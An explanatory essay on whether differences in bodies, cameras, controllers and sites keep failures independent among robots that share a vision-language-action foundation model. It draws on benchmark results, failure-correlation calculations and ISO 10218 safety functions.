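# Whether differences in hardware and environment keep robot failures independent when robots share a model

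## What do robots built on one model share, and what would independent failure mean?

A robot foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that many different robots can use, usually after further training (fine-tuning) for their own work. The older practice is to program each machine for one job, such as welding the same joint on every car frame. The best-known kind of robot foundation model is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction like "put the milk on the table" and produces movements. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that every leading company working on the hardest household and factory tasks now starts from a pretrained model.

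Robots that share a model may also share a defect, which could turn up in kitchens and warehouses that have nothing else in common. But the robots have different arms, cameras and motor control, and they work in different rooms. How much protection those differences give depends partly on how much of a robot comes from the shared model, and partly on what "independent failure" means.

### The layers of a robot

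A robot of this kind has roughly six layers. Fine-tuning the foundation model produces the robot's policy, the trained program that determines its next movements from sensor data. The remaining layers are engineering and the robot's surroundings.

| Layer | What it does or contains | Who else has the same one |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Links images and instructions to movements | Every robot on the same checkpoint (one fixed, saved version of the model's weights), whoever made it |
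| Fine-tuning | Fits the model to a maker's robot and tasks | That maker's robots, sometimes only those at one customer |
| Local controller | Turns the policy's output into motor commands | Robots from the same product line |
| Safety functions | Limit speed or stop the arm without relying on the model | The same product line, with settings for each site |
| Body, or embodiment | Joints, grippers, sensors and their placement | The same product line |
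| Site | Furniture, lighting, objects, people | At most the robots in the same building |

The controller has to fill in motor commands that the model doesn't supply. Jayaraj, an engineer at an agricultural robotics firm, noted in *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment* (2026) that many VLAs output whole actions or short runs of movement, while a common industrial motor-control loop runs about a thousand times a second.

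Robots mostly seem to be learning more from shared models and less from local data. In November 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia presented GR00T 2, a robot foundation model whose weights it planned to publish in December. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports that Nvidia trained it on about 403,000 hours of first-person video of people, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of remotely steered robots. Nearly all the hours of data behind such a robot are therefore common to all users of the model. Local data still has a large effect, since five demonstrations per new task, less than three minutes of data, raised the model's average success rate on 50 tasks from 40% to 95%. The robot also needs some general movement data of its own before the model fits its hardware.

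Robot makers may also share a second model. 智东西's *机器人开始自己学技能，AI帮忙搞研发！具身智能迎来新拐点* (2026) describes a rubbish-sorting demonstration in which OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra identified the items and gave visual guidance, while GR00T 2 moved the robot. Two companies with different robot models could still rent the same reasoning model. An industry source told the outlet that robot makers would still have to keep gathering large amounts of data from their own robots and sites.

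Even robots' bodies may become more alike. Nvidia now offers a reference design for a humanoid to draw more industrial robot makers into one software stack, according to Rojas (2026) in *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design*. The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026) lists Ambi Robotics, FieldAI and Skild AI among the partners already using Nvidia's robot technology. Operators also have a reason to keep a fleet on one policy. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), researchers fed the experience of up to 96 robots back into a shared policy, and success on five real-world tasks generally rose with the number of robots.

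### From a shared fault to a broken glass

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, a survey of risks for policymakers, give the example of a household humanoid that fails to work out that a full glass of milk on a tilted table is likely to end in broken glass. Spelled out, the chain from fault to harm might go like this:

1. The model has not learned that a full glass can slide off a slope. Every robot on that checkpoint has this shared fault, and on level tables nobody notices it.
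2. One evening somebody removes the folded card from under the table's short leg. This is the trigger, the situation that turns the fault into a wrong output.
3. The policy puts out a run of gripper positions that ends with the fingers opening above the slope.
4. The controller carries out those positions accurately.
5. The glass slides off, and someone steps on the pieces.

The slope was in plain view, so the mistake here is a semantic error, which is a mistake about what an instruction, object or situation means. If a tablecloth had hidden the slope from the camera, it would have been a perceptual error, which is a mistake about what is present or where it is. If the glass had slipped from the fingers on the way to the table, that would have been a control error, which is a mistake in carrying out a movement.

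Differences between robots can break this chain at any link, though some links are easier to break than others. One maker's fine-tuning data may include sloping surfaces, which would remove the fault from that maker's robots. Most homes have level tables, so the fault would not be triggered there. A camera at table height may show a slope that looks flat from a camera in the robot's head. A gripper with force sensors might detect the glass starting to slide before the fingers have fully opened, but this helps only if the controller can respond. A plastic cup would spill without shattering. A speed limit or a protective stop would not help here, because the arm moves slowly and touches nobody.

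In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety across the whole robot, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that failures rarely stay in the layer where they start. The glass is a mild example, since a gap in the model's training leads to a cut foot even though every layer in between works as intended.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that robot failures are independent may mean that there are no simultaneous failures, in which many robots fail within the same short period. This is very plausible for the milk fault, because short-legged tables do not all start wobbling at the same time. It is less plausible for a fault introduced by a software update. Feng and colleagues place updates sent over the network in a cloud layer that connects a whole fleet to its shared models, and an update can install the same fault across the fleet overnight. If the trigger is also common,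 such as any glass on any table, the failures will come close together.

A different claim is that robots do not make the same mistake. It concerns repeated failures, where one error appears in different robots at different times. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) describes a Cruise car that kept moving after a collision and a Waymo car that later hooked a metal barrier and kept pushing it, scraping five parked vehicles before it stopped. The two cars made the same mistake even though they came from rival companies, so a shared model is not the only possible cause of repeated failures.

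The remaining claim, that the failures do not add up to large harm, does not follow from either of the others. The expected number of failures in a fleet is the number of robots times the failure rate, however correlated the failures are, so a thousand spills spread over a year can injure as many people as a thousand spills in one morning. Simultaneous failures may also hurt no one, for example if a thousand robots all freeze at noon. The timing does affect whether emergency services, repair crews and the maker can cope.

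### Independence as a number

Two robots, A and B, fail independently if

P(A and B fail) = P(A) × P(B),

where P(A) is the probability that A fails and P(B) the probability that B fails. A great deal can hang on this multiplication. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers a stack of safeguards for an AI system, each of which fails one time in ten. With ten of them, and harm only if all ten fail, the probability of harm is one in ten billion, provided the failures are independent. If a single cause defeats all ten together, it is back to one in ten.

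For outcomes that are either success or failure, the failure correlation measures how far a pair of robots departs from independence:

correlation = [P(A and B fail) − P(A)P(B)] / √[P(A)(1 − P(A)) × P(B)(1 − P(B))]

It is 0 for independent robots, 1 for robots that always fail together, and negative if one tends to succeed where the other fails. Suppose both robots attempt the same 1,000 tasks, with these invented results:

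| | B fails | B succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| A succeeds | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Each robot fails 10% of the tasks, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on about 10 of the same tasks. They both fail on 55, and the formula gives (0.055 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.5. B fails 55% of the tasks that A fails.

When two robots have different bodies, the correlation between their failures can be misleading. If A fails 10% of tasks and B, with a clumsier hand, fails 20%, the correlation cannot exceed 0.67, even if B fails every task that A fails. B's extra failures lower the correlation without reducing the number of failures the two share.

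Whether failures count as independent also depends on how the trials are paired, and the same robots can correctly be called independent or perfectly correlated. Suppose robots with the milk fault always spill when the table is tilted and never otherwise, and one table in a hundred is tilted. If we compare robots in two unconnected homes at the same moment, both spill in one case in 10,000, which is 0.01 × 0.01, so the correlation is 0. If we give both robots the same series of tables, they spill on the same ones, so the correlation is 1.

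### The sceptical argument

The case for expecting failures to stay apart rests on five premises, each of which has somebody behind it.

1. Bodies differ. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks and defences, notes that humanoids, drones, vehicles and other platforms "differ dramatically" in their dynamics and in how much harm they could do.
2. Sensors differ. The same survey counts perception systems among the differences, and Jayaraj adds that camera geometry changes even after a customer has accepted a robot.
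3. Controllers differ. In Jayaraj's account, a local control stack turns the policy's output into motion within the safety limits of the installation, so a wrong output need not become a wrong movement.
4. Sites differ. Jayaraj writes that a fault on one production line often does not carry over to the next.
5. Fleets are small. Rivière and Denain found in February 2026 that autonomous machines were a small fraction of industrial robots and that most tasks involving handling or assembly remained largely in the lab.

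Together, these points suggest that physical harm from a shared model will stay local and uncorrelated, but none of the writers named here draws that conclusion. Jayaraj asked whether downloadable robot models will be as reusable as downloadable language models, and Rivière and Denain asked what robots can do. *Safety in Embodied AI* treats the variety of bodies as a problem because the field has no widely adopted way of classifying failures across platforms. When every maker describes failures in its own terms, it is hard to recognise the same failure in different makers' robots, which slightly weakens the sceptic's case.

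The premises also support different claims. Varied bodies, sensors and controllers give reason to doubt that a mistake will repeat, and varied sites give reason to doubt that robots will encounter the trigger at the same time. Fleet size affects the total harm, and it is the premise that will go out of date soonest.

### The opposing argument

The opposite view goes back at least to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which coined the term "foundation model". It compares a flaw in such a model to a manufacturing defect in a part that many cars or aeroplanes use. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) adds that if the whole field of language processing builds on one or a few models, their quirks could cause systemic failures on a new scale.

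Robots' bodies and controllers do differ, but the lower layers mostly check whether a movement is feasible and within limits, not whether it is the right thing to do. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where the tilt, flow and path are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Barez wants safety layers that do not depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people that a robot's arm cannot enter. Such a zone could stop the kettle, but it would not stop the glass of milk, whatever body the robot had.

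Local repairs may not reach the cause either. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robots that run on foundation models, finds that developers often place protections at the layer where the harm appears, which suppresses the symptom but leaves the upstream weakness in place. Changing suppliers is not an obvious solution, since King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) reports that every language model the researchers tested for use in robots failed critical safety checks.

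The last step is a prediction that as makers improve grippers and controllers, control errors will become rarer, and errors of meaning and perception, which come with the model, will make up a growing share of those that remain. In a larger fleet, each such error can appear in more robots. None of these works tests this prediction, and it could fail if fine-tuning on each maker's data removed different errors. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* called for research into whether adapted versions of one model fail uniformly, and insisted that homogenisation "is not inevitable". Three years later, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) still asked whether fine-tuning could make language-model agents diverse enough to avoid failing together. The useful measurement is therefore the share of harmful robot failures that begin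 with a mistake of meaning or perception that survives fine-tuning. If that share is small, the sceptic is close to right whatever the size of the fleet.

### Shared models in two reviews of AI risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that reliance on a small number of models creates single points of failure. According to the report, a fault in a model that powers many applications can spread to all of them, and fixing it after release is difficult because the fix disrupts operations. The fields it names are healthcare, finance and education. It adds that AI agents built on the same base model may show correlated failures, but that evidence of this from deployed systems is limited.

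In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues discussed robots separately, in their account of what AI could not yet do. They listed household work among the tasks that most experts thought were beyond general-purpose AI, and noted that VLAs did poorly with unusual object shapes and unexpected events. Robots have improved since then. 易 reports that by November GR00T 2 was assembling three kinds of toy, succeeding in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts at each.

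*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses "homogeneity and correlated failures". It argues that few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so many agents will probably run on a handful of similar models with the same weak points and biases. Overlapping training data makes the models even more alike. The paper mentions physical machines only in passing, for instance when it cites automated warehouses as a tightly controlled setting where groups of AI agents already operate. It proposes monitoring for correlated behaviour, releasing model updates gradually, and diversifying agents and their underlying models. These proposals diversify software, and the paper does not address whether using different arms, cameras or kitchens would also make failures less correlated.

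## Does the same model fail differently in a different body?

The same model often fails differently in a different body. When two robots run policies fine-tuned from the same model, one can complete a task every time while the other never does. But when researchers ran a single checkpoint in five simulated robots, nearly half the failures of the best three came from three tasks that all five failed. Present evidence suggests that a different body adds new failures more reliably than it removes those that come from the model.

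### How one output becomes different movements

Suppose a policy is about to make a robot pick up a mug. Two robots may end up moving differently for any of these reasons:

1. Their cameras sit in different places, so the model receives different images and may put out different numbers from the start.
2. The same numbers mean different things on different bodies. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Foundation to Application*, describe LingBot-VLA 2.0, a VLA that uses one list of 55 numbers for every robot: 28 for the joints and hand positions of two arms, 14 for grippers and fingers, 9 for the waist, head and wheels, and 4 spare. A robot with one arm leaves the other arm's slots empty. An elbow angle that brings a short arm to the mug takes a long arm past it.
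3. If the model gives a position for the hand instead, each robot has to work out joint angles that reach it. Sometimes no such angles exist, or a joint hits its limit and the hand stops short.
4. Each controller fits the movement to its own motors. Jayaraj points out that smoothing a command can make it look cleaner while the tool arrives late.
5. Soft fingers may close around the mug even if they arrive a little off centre, where stiff ones would push it away.
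6. Friction changes, tools wear and calibration drifts, so two robots from the same production line grow apart over the months.

Mirrored commands can produce different results even on a single robot. Jayaraj, a robotics engineer, describes a small four-legged robot that turned cleanly to the right but dragged its feet and lost contact with the ground when the same command was mirrored to turn it left. On the left turn, its legs ended up in a different part of their motors' range and loaded the body differently.

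Something similar happens at customers' sites, which he calls site drift. A robot that passed its acceptance test slowly stops matching the process it works in as someone nudges a camera, the gripper gets softer, the fixture that holds the part moves, and dirt builds up. When a line stops, technicians compare the last good cycle with the faulty one before they blame the policy, because the model may be producing the same output as in the acceptance test. This is the background to his claim that a fault on one line often does not generalise to the next.

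The claim is plausible for factories, though Jayaraj gives no counts. There is also a selection effect, because a factory robot has to pass an acceptance test on the task it will do. That test would probably catch any error the model makes on every ordinary cycle, so local drift would cause many of the failures that appear after handover. A household robot isn't tested on each table it will encounter. Jayaraj also mentions that customers' contracts restrict data sharing, which would make it hard to notice a fault that recurred elsewhere.

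### One checkpoint in four real robots

Holding the model fixed helps show what the body contributes. In *Dream4ACT*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 720 demonstrations, 60 for each pairing of a robot with a task, and ran the same checkpoint on four robots. The Franka and the UR5e have one arm each, and the other two robots have two. The model predicts pictures of the robot's coming postures as four virtual cameras would see them. A solver then uses a geometric description of the particular robot to search for joint angles that match the pictures.

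Each robot made 20 attempts at each task, against changed backgrounds and with extra objects on the table, neither of which had appeared in the demonstrations. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Robot | Place block | Wipe plate | Stack blocks | Store item in drawer | Average of first two | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha-Agilex | 85 | 90 | 20 | 50 | 87.5 | 61.3 |
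| TienYi2.5 Pro | 90 | 80 | 30 | 65 | 85.0 | 66.3 |
| Franka | 90 | 85 | – | – | 87.5 | – |
| UR5e | 85 | 95 | – | – | 90.0 | – |

On the two tasks that all four robots attempted, their averages were within five percentage points of each other, or two attempts out of 40. Both two-armed robots did worst at stacking and next worst at the drawer. So the body made little difference to how often the robots failed or which tasks they failed most often. It may still have affected which attempts failed. The Aloha-Agilex and the Franka each failed five of their 40 attempts at the shared tasks, and those failures could have occurred in five matching scenes or in ten unrelated ones.

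### One checkpoint in five simulated robots

Zhu and colleagues ran a larger comparison in simulation, again with one checkpoint for all the robots. Five pairs of arms attempted the same 31 tasks, 50 times each, half of them with varied backgrounds, clutter and lighting. Three of the pairs (Aloha-Agilex, Piper and ARX-X5) succeeded 81 to 82% of the time, the Franka pair 63% and the UR5 pair 31%.

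Every robot did badly at three tasks: putting coloured blocks in order, stacking two blocks and opening a microwave. Each robot made 150 attempts at these tasks and failed 128 to 139 of them. For the three best robots, these failures made up 47 to 48% of all their failures.

In plain scenes, a separately trained checkpoint of the same design succeeded 96% of the time with the coloured blocks and 100% of the time at stacking, so this kind of model can do both tasks, though it managed the microwave only 47% of the time. Four of the five robots also put blocks in order of size in more than half of their attempts, so their arms could arrange blocks. The fault therefore seems to lie in the shared checkpoint, but the success rates are not enough to tell whether the robots misread the colours, misunderstood the instruction or had learned a bad sequence of movements.

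Other failures came from the body. The three best robots placed a shoe correctly at least 90% of the time, against 4% for the Franka pair and 6% for the UR5 pair. Zhu and colleagues explain that each of these pairs was assembled in the simulator from two single arms, not designed as a pair, which may have upset their coordination. The solver was also less accurate for them. Even with perfect pictures, it misplaced the UR5's hand by about 12 millimetres and 21 degrees on average, compared with less than 2 millimetres and 2 degrees for the best three.

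These results allow a rough calculation of the failure correlation, based on how often an Aloha-Agilex and a second robot would both fail the same task, picked at random from the 31. The figures below are calculated from the published success rates and assume that attempts at the same task are otherwise independent, so they leave out any correlation that would come from both robots facing the same scene.

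| Second robot | Its failure rate | Both fail | Both would fail if independent | Failure correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Aloha-Agilex | 17.8% | 9.2% | 3.2% | 0.41 |
| Piper | 18.1% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 0.38 |
| ARX-X5 | 18.8% | 9.6% | 3.3% | 0.42 |
| Franka pair | 36.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% | 0.23 |
| UR5 pair | 69.0% | 14.7% | 12.3% | 0.14 |

Replacing the second Aloha-Agilex with an ARX-X5 barely changes the correlation. Using a UR5 instead lowers it to 0.14, but that is because the UR5 fails at most tasks. It would fail in 83% of the cases where the Aloha-Agilex fails, so it would be a poor backup.

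Almost all of this correlation comes from the three bad tasks. Without them, it falls to 0.04 for the Piper, 0.09 for the ARX-X5 and 0.11 for a second Aloha-Agilex. Even identical robots failed nearly independently on the remaining 28 tasks, so there was little correlation for a different body to remove. How correlated a fleet's failures look depends heavily on whether its work includes the few tasks that the checkpoint gets wrong.

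### When each robot has its own fine-tuning

Running one checkpoint on every robot is still unusual. More often each robot gets its own fine-tuned policy, and success rates can then differ enormously between bodies. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested four models on the same nine tasks on each of two dual-arm robots, training a separate policy for each combination of model and robot. LingBot-VLA 2.0 took a keychain out of a drawer 100% of the time on the Agilex Cobot Magic and 0% on the Galaxea R1 Pro.

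This is probably the sceptic's strongest single result, and it isn't limited to one model. The other three models succeeded at the keychain task 10, 20 and 60% of the time on the Agilex, and all three scored 0% on the Galaxea. When four models fail on the same robot, the cause more likely lies in the robot, its cameras or its demonstrations than in the models. The researchers point to arm geometry, camera viewpoints and the way actions map onto each body.

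The Galaxea did better than the Agilex at replacing a paper roll, so it wasn't simply the worse robot. One of the models, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded at that task 50% of the time on the Galaxea and 10% on the Agilex. But LingBot-VLA 2.0 never completed the block-sorting, egg-packing or tool-packing tasks on either robot.

An earlier and much larger test supports the same conclusion. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the first LingBot-VLA with other models on four types of robot, in 22,500 attempts at 100 tasks. No type of robot was best for every model. Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 succeeded 14.3% of the time on the Galaxea and 3.3% on an AgileX robot, while π0.5 did slightly better on the AgileX (17.2%) than on the Galaxea (14.1%). For each task, they tested every model on the same machine that had recorded the demonstrations,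 to remove variation in the hardware. This precaution makes sense only if two units of the same product can differ enough to distort the results.

Each robot had its own demonstrations as well as its own body, so the body may not explain all of these gaps. A robot may fail at the keychain because its arm cannot reach well into the drawer, or because the person who steered it during data collection handled drawers poorly. *The Great March 100* (2026), the benchmark behind both LingBot tests, attributes low success partly to unsuitable arm configurations and partly to scattered or insufficient training data.

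### When each robot has its own tasks

Comparisons become harder still if the robots do different work. Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, fine-tuned GR00T N1.7, π0.5 and their own model, LM-X, for seven tasks on four robots, with 20 attempts per task. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Task | Robot | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | LM-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a tape roll | AgileX-Aloha | 75 | 45 | 65 |
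| Insert a small part | Astribot S1 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Sort tableware | Astribot S1 | 20 | 15 | 90 |
| Fold a T-shirt | Astribot S1 | 60 | 30 | 80 |
| Insert batteries | Tianji-Marvin | 35 | 50 | 40 |
| Place a bottle, two arms | Loong S1 | 75 | 40 | 90 |
| Place a bottle, one arm | Loong S1 | 70 | 75 | 70 |

The table cannot separate the effect of the robot's body from the effect of the task, because no task appears on more than one robot. GR00T N1.7 did much better on the Loong S1 than on the Astribot S1, but the Loong S1 only had to move a bottle and a tray. On the Astribot S1 alone, the same model's success ranged from 20 to 60% depending on the task. The table is better evidence of differences between models, whose success at inserting the small part ranged from 0 to 80% on the same robot.

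RoboChallenge (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a set of ten robots that outside researchers can test their models on over the internet, has the same limitation, because it assigns each of its 30 tasks to a single type of robot. The paper also reports noise that could easily be mistaken for an effect of the body. With the same props, task and model, the measured success rate sometimes went from 0 to 100% or back, partly because testers put the objects back in different positions between attempts. Testers who wanted a model to do well, knowingly or not, found the positions where it tended to succeed. The organisers now lay a reference photograph over the live camera image and have the tester move the objects until the two match.

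Researchers need the outcome of each attempt to tell whether two robots fail in the same scenes, because even a perfectly controlled success rate would not show this. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) publishes these outcomes for seven models in two set-ups. Driving could provide a larger test, since comma.ai's driver-assistance program, openpilot, runs on cars from many manufacturers. A record of its mistakes by road situation and make of car would help separate errors caused by the program from those caused by the vehicle.

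### Sorting failures by type

Another approach is to look at how robots fail. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, ran four models on a cheap tabletop arm whose joints have some play and whose motors are imprecise. Each model made 20 attempts at each of four tasks, 320 in all. The researchers then sorted the failures into four types:

- an unstable grasp, where the robot fails to get hold of the object or lets it slip;
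- a repetition loop, where it keeps making the same movements without progress;
- a state mismatch, where it carries on as if something were true that isn't, for example moving an empty gripper to the box after a failed grasp;
- a misalignment, where it does the right thing but not precisely enough.

Unstable grasps occurred in 91 to 100% of the failed attempts, regardless of which model controlled the robot. State mismatches varied much more, from 46% of failures with π0.5 to 98% with ACT, a policy that learns from demonstrations without vision-language pretraining. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if control errors came mostly from the arm and errors about the state of the scene came mostly from the model.

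This evidence has two problems. Yu and Qiu write that each failure receives one main type, but ACT's percentages add up to about 300, so the same failure often counts under several types and we can't tell which problem came first. The labels also describe what an observer sees, which may not be the cause. If a model misjudges where a pen is and the gripper closes on the pen's edge, the pen slips and the failure looks like an unstable grasp, although it began as a perceptual error.

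The colour-sorting task was supposed to test whether the robot picks the right block, but π0.5 failed it 18 times out of 20. All 18 failures included an unstable grasp, and only five included a state mismatch. The arm may have been the obstacle, but to find out, someone would have to run the same checkpoint on a better arm and sort its failures the same way. Yu and Qiu used only one type of robot and call for comparisons across several.

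### When does a different camera help?

Sensors need separate treatment from arms and grippers because they supply the model's input, while arms and grippers carry out its output. A different camera can remove an error if the old one produced nearly the same image for two situations that require different movements. If the images already differed but the model treated them alike, changing the camera doesn't address the cause, because the same encoder (the part of the model that turns images into numbers) can misread the new images too.

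LM-X is an example of the helpful case. The model chooses movements and also estimates from the camera images how well the task is going. In one test, the estimate dropped after the gripper lifted a pear by its thin stem. Lou and colleagues could not tell from the available views whether the grip was insecure or only looked that way, and they suggest that more viewpoints or contact sensing might settle it. A robot with force sensors in its fingers could plausibly avoid this error. The glass on the tilted table is the opposite case, because the slope was already visible.

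A better camera may also make no difference if the model shrinks its images and loses the extra detail. The models in RoboChallenge worked with images of 224 by 224 pixels. Yakefu and colleagues connect this resolution with the results on tasks that needed precise positioning, where the average success rate was 18%, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

Models also don't respond to every change in the image. When Yakefu and colleagues altered one picture from a typical run and covered parts of it, the models' output movements stayed largely the same. This stability is reassuring when the original output is correct, but it also suggests that a wrong output will often stay wrong with a different background or a slightly different camera. A 2025 demonstration on one picture is thin evidence, though the two-armed robots in Dream4ACT are consistent with this. One had Intel cameras and the other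 had Orbbec cameras, and both were worst at stacking blocks.

Some developers want to make a robot's viewpoint irrelevant. The navigation system *Uni-LaViRA* (2026) ran identical language and vision models on a wheeled robot with two arms, a humanoid and a four-legged robot, changing only the low-level controller and the computer that ran the models. The same written prompt about a panoramic view worked on all three, which the researchers take as evidence that their design removes the effect of viewpoint. If they are right, differences in height or camera position would also give little protection against a shared mistake about what is in view. The trigger for such a mistake could still be local. Shifts in lighting disrupted the vision model's confidence in the real world, which had not happened in simulation.

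### The reply from cross-embodiment training

Robot developers are trying to overcome this hardware variety by training one model on many bodies, so that behaviour learned on one carries over to another. The better this works, the less reason there is to expect different bodies to fail differently. LingBot-VLA 2.0 learned from 50,000 hours of movement by 20 kinds of robot and 10,000 hours of first-person video of people. The part that produces its actions has one component that handles every action on every robot, alongside others that specialise.

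LM-X goes further by giving the component that estimates progress no information about the robot's joints, so that it judges the scene and doesn't memorise particular bodies. If it misjudges a scene on one robot, it may well misjudge the same scene on another. There is some evidence that ability carries over between robots. The Loong S1 came out in August 2026 and is not in LM-X's pretraining data, yet after fine-tuning the model succeeded in 90% and 70% of attempts at the two bottle tasks.

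Even if this is true, mistakes may not carry over equally well. Training on many bodies may keep a model from learning shortcuts that work from only one camera position, which would leave it with fewer errors to pass on. Fine-tuning could remove more of these errors, and Lou and colleagues fine-tuned on 500 to 1,200 episodes per task. The carry-over is also far from complete, as the UR5 pair's 31% shows.

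But the simulated robots suggest that a better body removes other failures and leaves the ones that come from the model. Total failures in 1,550 attempts drop from 1,070 on the UR5 pair to 291 on the ARX-X5, while failures on the three tasks that the checkpoint got wrong go from 132 to 139. Those tasks therefore rise from 12% to 48% of all failures. Fixing them would require changing the model, which might be quick. Another checkpoint of the same design did two of the three tasks almost perfectly, so one round of retraining could fix them on all five robots at once.

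## Do local controllers and safety functions stop a model's errors?

Local controllers and safety functions can stop a model's error when it makes the robot move too fast, press too hard or come too close to somebody. They cannot detect that a movement within those limits is the wrong one. A robot's mass and speed strongly affect how much harm it does when it hits someone, which is a good argument that hardware differences matter. But the protections can also fail together, especially now that some of them rely on AI to recognise people.

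### From an action chunk to a motor command

Engineers call a VLA's short run of planned movements an action chunk. With invented but plausible numbers, turning one into motor commands while the robot reaches for a cup might work like this:

1. The model takes in camera images and puts out 25 target positions for the gripper, 20 milliseconds apart, which together cover half a second.
2. The controller converts the targets to joint angles and fills each gap with about 20 smaller steps.
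3. It trims any command that would take a joint past the end of its range or exceed a limit on speed or motor torque.
4. Every millisecond, the servo loop compares each joint's measured angle with the commanded one and adjusts the motor current.
5. Separate safety functions monitor speed, position, force or the distance to people, and stop the robot if a value leaves its permitted range.

If a child reaches for the same cup just after step 1, the model will not use an image of the child until the next chunk, half a second later. In that time, a gripper moving at one metre per second travels half a metre. The servo loop runs 500 times, but it only has information about the joints and motors, not the child.

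| Layer | What it measures | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's next chunk | Camera images, sometimes touch | A change in the scene | Anything the model misinterprets again |
| Controller limits | Commanded angles, speeds and torques | Movements outside the robot's limits | A wrong movement within them |
| Servo loop | Joint angles and motor currents | A joint that lags or meets resistance | A wrong target, accurately reached |
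| Safety functions | Speed, force, position, distance to people | Too fast, too hard, too close | The wrong object or the wrong contents |

Some controllers are themselves neural networks. Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse humanoid Digit, has described controlling the robot's whole body with a small one. Jayaraj reports that it has fewer than a million parameters and learned from decades of simulated time. According to Nvidia, Agility then runs the controller in a second physics simulator, because differences in how the two simulators handle contact expose its weak points. A network like this is trained differently from a VLA, so there is no obvious reason for both to fail in the same situations. But all the robots in a product line can carry the same controller, so they would also share any fault in it.

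### The main protections

In February 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a revised version of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot by itself, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the tools, the workpieces and the task program. Three of the standard's protections are most relevant to a model's errors.

A protective stop halts the robot automatically, for example when someone opens a gate or steps through a light beam. An emergency stop needs a person to press a button.

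Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from people to stop before it reaches them. The minimum distance is roughly

person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + braking distance + a margin for measurement error.

Suppose someone walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a small arm moving at 1 metre per second, and the system takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop the arm. In that time the person covers 0.64 metres and the arm 0.25, so the system has to trigger the stop at about 0.9 metres plus the margin. A humanoid that walks at 1.5 metres per second and needs a second to halt without falling would have to start stopping at about 2.7 metres plus the margin. These speeds and times are assumed, but they show how the same rule leaves different robots very different amounts of room to work in.

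Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps its force below a threshold. Part 2 sets limits for quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part against something, and transient contact, a brief blow from which the body part can recoil.

These protections all work without information about the robot's task. A laser scanner that measures distance will stop an arm in front of a person even if the model has misclassified that person as a coat stand. They are therefore valuable against a shared fault, because whatever causes the model's error has no effect on the scanner.

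The hardware that runs safety functions can also be very reliable. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes a separate safety computer on Digit whose functions meet performance level d, which allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. That rate covers failures of the safety function itself and does not include errors the function was never meant to catch.

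ISO leaves much of the risk to be assessed for each installation. Part 2 avoids the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can validate only a particular application as safe for working alongside people. To show how risk varies, it compares a small, hot metal bolt, which is harmful, with a large box of paper tissues, which is harmless. Engineers can assess that difference if they know beforehand what the robot will handle. Robot foundation models are attractive largely because they let robots handle objects that nobody listed, but the assessment won't cover those objects, and a semantic error involving one of them could do harm.

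ISO 10218 excludes household products, places open to the public, and the hazards of loads such as acids and molten metal. A kitchen robot may still have a force limit or a protective stop, but the standard doesn't require one.

### Three errors on two robots

Imagine a light arm fixed to a bench and a full-size humanoid, both running policies from the same model, with the same three faults.

A model shared by a robot arm and a humanoid might fail to detect a person's forearm and plan a path through it. On the robot arm, a scanner can trigger a stop before contact, or a force limit can end the push soon after. The humanoid needs more distance to stop and has to stay upright while it does. Both robots can still avoid serious harm if their safety functions detect the forearm without relying on the model. The outcome of the same error therefore depends mostly on each robot's local controllers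 and safety functions.

A model might mistake a paper cup of hot coffee for a ceramic mug and command too firm a grip. A weak gripper may only dent the cup, while one built for crates could flatten it. The robot can measure the force that results from this mistake. Boston Dynamics (2026) lists touch sensors in the fingers and palms of its humanoid, Atlas, and a controller that uses them could stop the hand from closing further as the cup gives way. A general force limit is less helpful because it is meant to protect people, and a force that spares a finger may still crush paper.

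A model could mistake a jug of drain cleaner for a jug of water and fill a drinking cup with it, harming someone who drinks from the cup ten minutes later. Limits on speed, distance and force would not trigger a stop, because the jug's weight and tilt are ordinary, nobody is standing near the robot as it pours, and nothing spills.

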